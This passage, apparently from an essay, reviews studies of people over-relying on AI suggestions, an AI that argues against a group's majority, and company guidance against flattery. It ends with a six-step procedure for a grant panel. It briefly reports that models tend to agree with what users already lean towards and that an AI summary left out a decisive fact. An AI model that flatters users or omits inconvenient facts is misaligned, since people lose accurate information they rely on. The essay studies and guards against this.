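Deciding on each suggestion separately did not help much by itself. Of the students who did this without having to give reasons, 31% accepted all eight suggestions, compared with 32% of another group who could accept everything at once. Of the students who had to give reasons, 16% accepted all eight, although the difference from the 31% could be due to chance.

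Many of the reasons were shallow. Students accepted flawed suggestions with comments such as "worth adding" or "it's reasonable", and some repeated the benefits described in the AI's suggestions. When they rejected the invented theory, they most often said that it contradicted their hypothesis or was unrelated to it. Only 14 of the students who rejected it mentioned a factual problem. A student who rejects an invented theory because it contradicts her hypothesis might accept one that supports it.

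Tao and colleagues could not separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of taking longer. Being asked for a reason may also have made students suspect that some suggestions were bad, although general suspicion should have made them reject more of the sound ones too. The students who noticed the invention often relied on what they already knew about theories of learning, so requiring a reason may mainly help people who know the subject.

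The added time was modest. Among students who did not accept everything, the median time for all eight decisions was about five minutes with reasons and two without, a difference of about 22 seconds per suggestion. For 40 suggestions, that would add about 15 minutes. If four of the 40 were flawed and people behaved as they did in the experiment, they would accept an average of 1.6 flawed suggestions with reasons and 2.6 without. However, half of the suggestions in the experiment were flawed, and people may become less careful when flaws are rare.

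The type of question also matters. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. One group identified the assumptions behind steps in the plan, another considered what would happen if an important step changed or failed, a third did both, and a fourth had no extra questions. The group that only identified assumptions accepted fewer faulty drafts than the group that only considered changes and failures, but no group accepted significantly fewer than the one without questions.

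An analysis that adjusted for differences between people and tasks ranked the two types of question in the opposite order. It also reversed the raw difference in accuracy between tasks with and without errors, so the team may have coded the results backwards. The experiment therefore gives little reason to add either type. People rated the combination as most helpful, although it did not work best, so a panel has reason not to choose its forcing steps by how useful they feel.

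### An AI that argues against the group

A junior member of a grant panel may keep quiet when she disagrees, especially if senior colleagues can affect her career. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested whether an AI that argued against the majority would help. They formed 12 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". The seniors could decide whether the junior received a bonus, and the briefings gave the junior reasons to prefer a bolder choice. Each group discussed two business decisions by text, such as whom to promote. In one of them, an AI based on GPT-4o posted a counter-argument after about every eight messages.

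Satisfaction with the decision process rose from 5.1 to 5.6 out of 7 when the AI took part, and satisfaction with the outcome rose from 5.3 to 5.9. Juniors' ratings rose most. Their sense that they could speak safely rose from 3.7 to 4.1, but this change could be due to chance, and their rating remained about two points below the seniors'. Reported workload did not rise significantly. One junior said that "it wasn't just me who had a different opinion", but a senior reported increasingly ignoring the AI as the discussion went on.

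The experiment doesn't show that the decisions improved, because it measured their quality only by the members' own satisfaction. The AI would have objected to a good choice too, so its objections were no evidence that the groups were wrong. Its arguments could still be useful if they raised something the group had overlooked. A senior who ignores a routine objection may be reacting sensibly, but may also miss a good argument. A panel could reduce this problem by asking for counter-arguments once, after provisionally choosing its finalists, and requiring a member to answer each one.

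### How the AI itself should behave

AI companies can also train their models to support people's judgment, so that users don't need special software. In the constitution for Claude that it published in January 2026 and uses in training, Anthropic accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, but Claude should respond differently to someone who wants to improve. Anthropic also asks Claude to avoid flattery, to avoid encouraging reliance that doesn't serve the person, and to help people reason well by their own standards. It recognises that people sensibly trust good doctors and encyclopaedias, but it wants their trust to depend on how reliable the source is.

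The 2025 versions of the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave, contained similar guidance. The model should not change its factual answers to suit how a user words a question. When people ask for criticism, it should give an honest assessment instead of praise. It may point out that a request seems to conflict with the person's broader goals, but should then respect their decision.

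Both companies therefore ask for something between obedience and tutoring. If a panel wants forty summaries, the AI should write them without first making the members explain their criteria. But it should mention the hospital's promise on page 14 even if the panel has said it expects to reject the clinic. When the panel asks whether its five choices look right, the AI should assess the applications as well as the panel's confidence.

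The tests of agreement described earlier suggest that models only partly meet these standards, since they tend to favour whatever the user already leans towards. But the tests didn't directly measure compliance with either document, and for some choices, such as a cat's name, the user's preference can be a good reason to agree.

Testing whether models discourage the wrong kind of reliance is harder. Sharma and colleagues saw Claude write complete scripts for people, but those scripts date from December 2025, before Anthropic published the constitution, and a transcript seldom shows whether the person would endorse such help on reflection. Secretarial work would be easier to test. Researchers could give a model the same application several times, varying only which project the user says they prefer, and check whether the decisive facts stay in the summary. They could also ask users a month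 later whether they were glad the AI had done the work for them.

### Who should decide how much friction there is

Extra steps can seem paternalistic. An experienced panel member may know when she needs to read a file, and she could reasonably resent software that makes her type a reason before it shows her a ranking. She may switch to a tool that doesn't. Kewenig and colleagues expect people to decline optional support that feels less helpful, because its benefits appear only after the work is done. Required steps also leave less time to compare the finalists.

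One reply is that people may want some friction once they have thought about it, just as someone might ask a colleague to check her work even though she dislikes being corrected. In a separate set of interviews, Ghosh and colleagues had 12 people work with and without the forcing questions. Ten said they would want at least one type of question in their everyday tools, and the other two preferred their own ways of checking. They had used the questions for only an hour and were talking to a researcher, so they may have been more positive than they would be after a month of daily use.

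Whether friction is paternalistic also depends on whom it protects. A step that stops someone from losing her own writing skills restricts her for her own good, and she should normally be able to turn it off. A step that makes a caseworker open an asylum transcript protects the claimant, who has no say in which software the caseworker uses. Grant applicants are in a similar position, although they have less to lose, so a foundation can require its panel to read some files in full for the same reason it requires members to declare conflicts of interest. If the panel itself adopts such a rule before the round begins, the people bound by the rule have agreed to it.

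### A procedure for the forty applications

The panel could apply these findings in six steps. Nobody has tested the whole procedure, and the evidence for its parts varies.

| Step | What the panel does | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Judge a sample first | Before seeing any AI output, all three members read and score the same six randomly chosen files | Partly tested: deciding first was one of the forcing steps that reduced over-reliance in 2021. Inference: that judging six files helps with the other 34 |
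| Ask for omissions | For each summary, ask which facts left out could change a reader's view, with page numbers | Inference |
| Ask for counter-evidence | Ask for the strongest case against each likely winner and for the best of the rest | Partly tested: a mixture of arguments moved people away from their first leanings. Inference: that it improves a choice of grants |
| Open low-ranked files | Read six of the bottom thirty in full, chosen at random | Inference, supported by the arithmetic below |
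| Write reasons | Give a specific reason, with a page number, before accepting the AI's view of an application | Tested on students' writing suggestions. Inference: the page number |
| Ask neutrally | Have the AI assess the ten finalists without revealing the panel's five | Tested on models' answers. Inference: the effect on a panel's choice |

Each member would read the sample, about 120 of the 800 pages, and could then compare their scores with the other members' and the AI's. If the members disagree among themselves, they may need to settle their criteria before asking for a ranking. If they agree with each other but not with the AI, they have a reason to distrust its ranking, though six files are too few to measure its accuracy. They should also treat their own scores as provisional, because in Su and colleagues' experiment, people who had to state a position first wrote fewer counter-arguments.

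Asking the AI what it left out cannot replace opening the files, because the AI that left out the hospital's promise may do so again. Page numbers make its answers easier to check. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking them took less effort than solving the problem alone. A reader can turn to page 14 in seconds, but checking a summary without page numbers can mean reading the whole application.

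The random check is better at revealing a bad ranking than at rescuing a particular applicant. If one strong application is among the bottom thirty, a panel that opens six of them has only a 20% chance of finding it. If there are three, the panel has about a 50% chance of finding at least one. Finding none is weak evidence that the ranking is sound, since even if there were ten, the panel would miss them all about 7% of the time. But if the panel finds one, it should stop using the ranking to decide which files to read.

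For the final question, the panel should write down its five choices without showing them to the AI. It should start a new chat, so that the AI cannot infer the choices from earlier messages, and list the ten finalists in random order. The AI may still share the panel's mistakes, but if it ranks one of the five low, a member can check the AI's reasons against the file before the letters go out.
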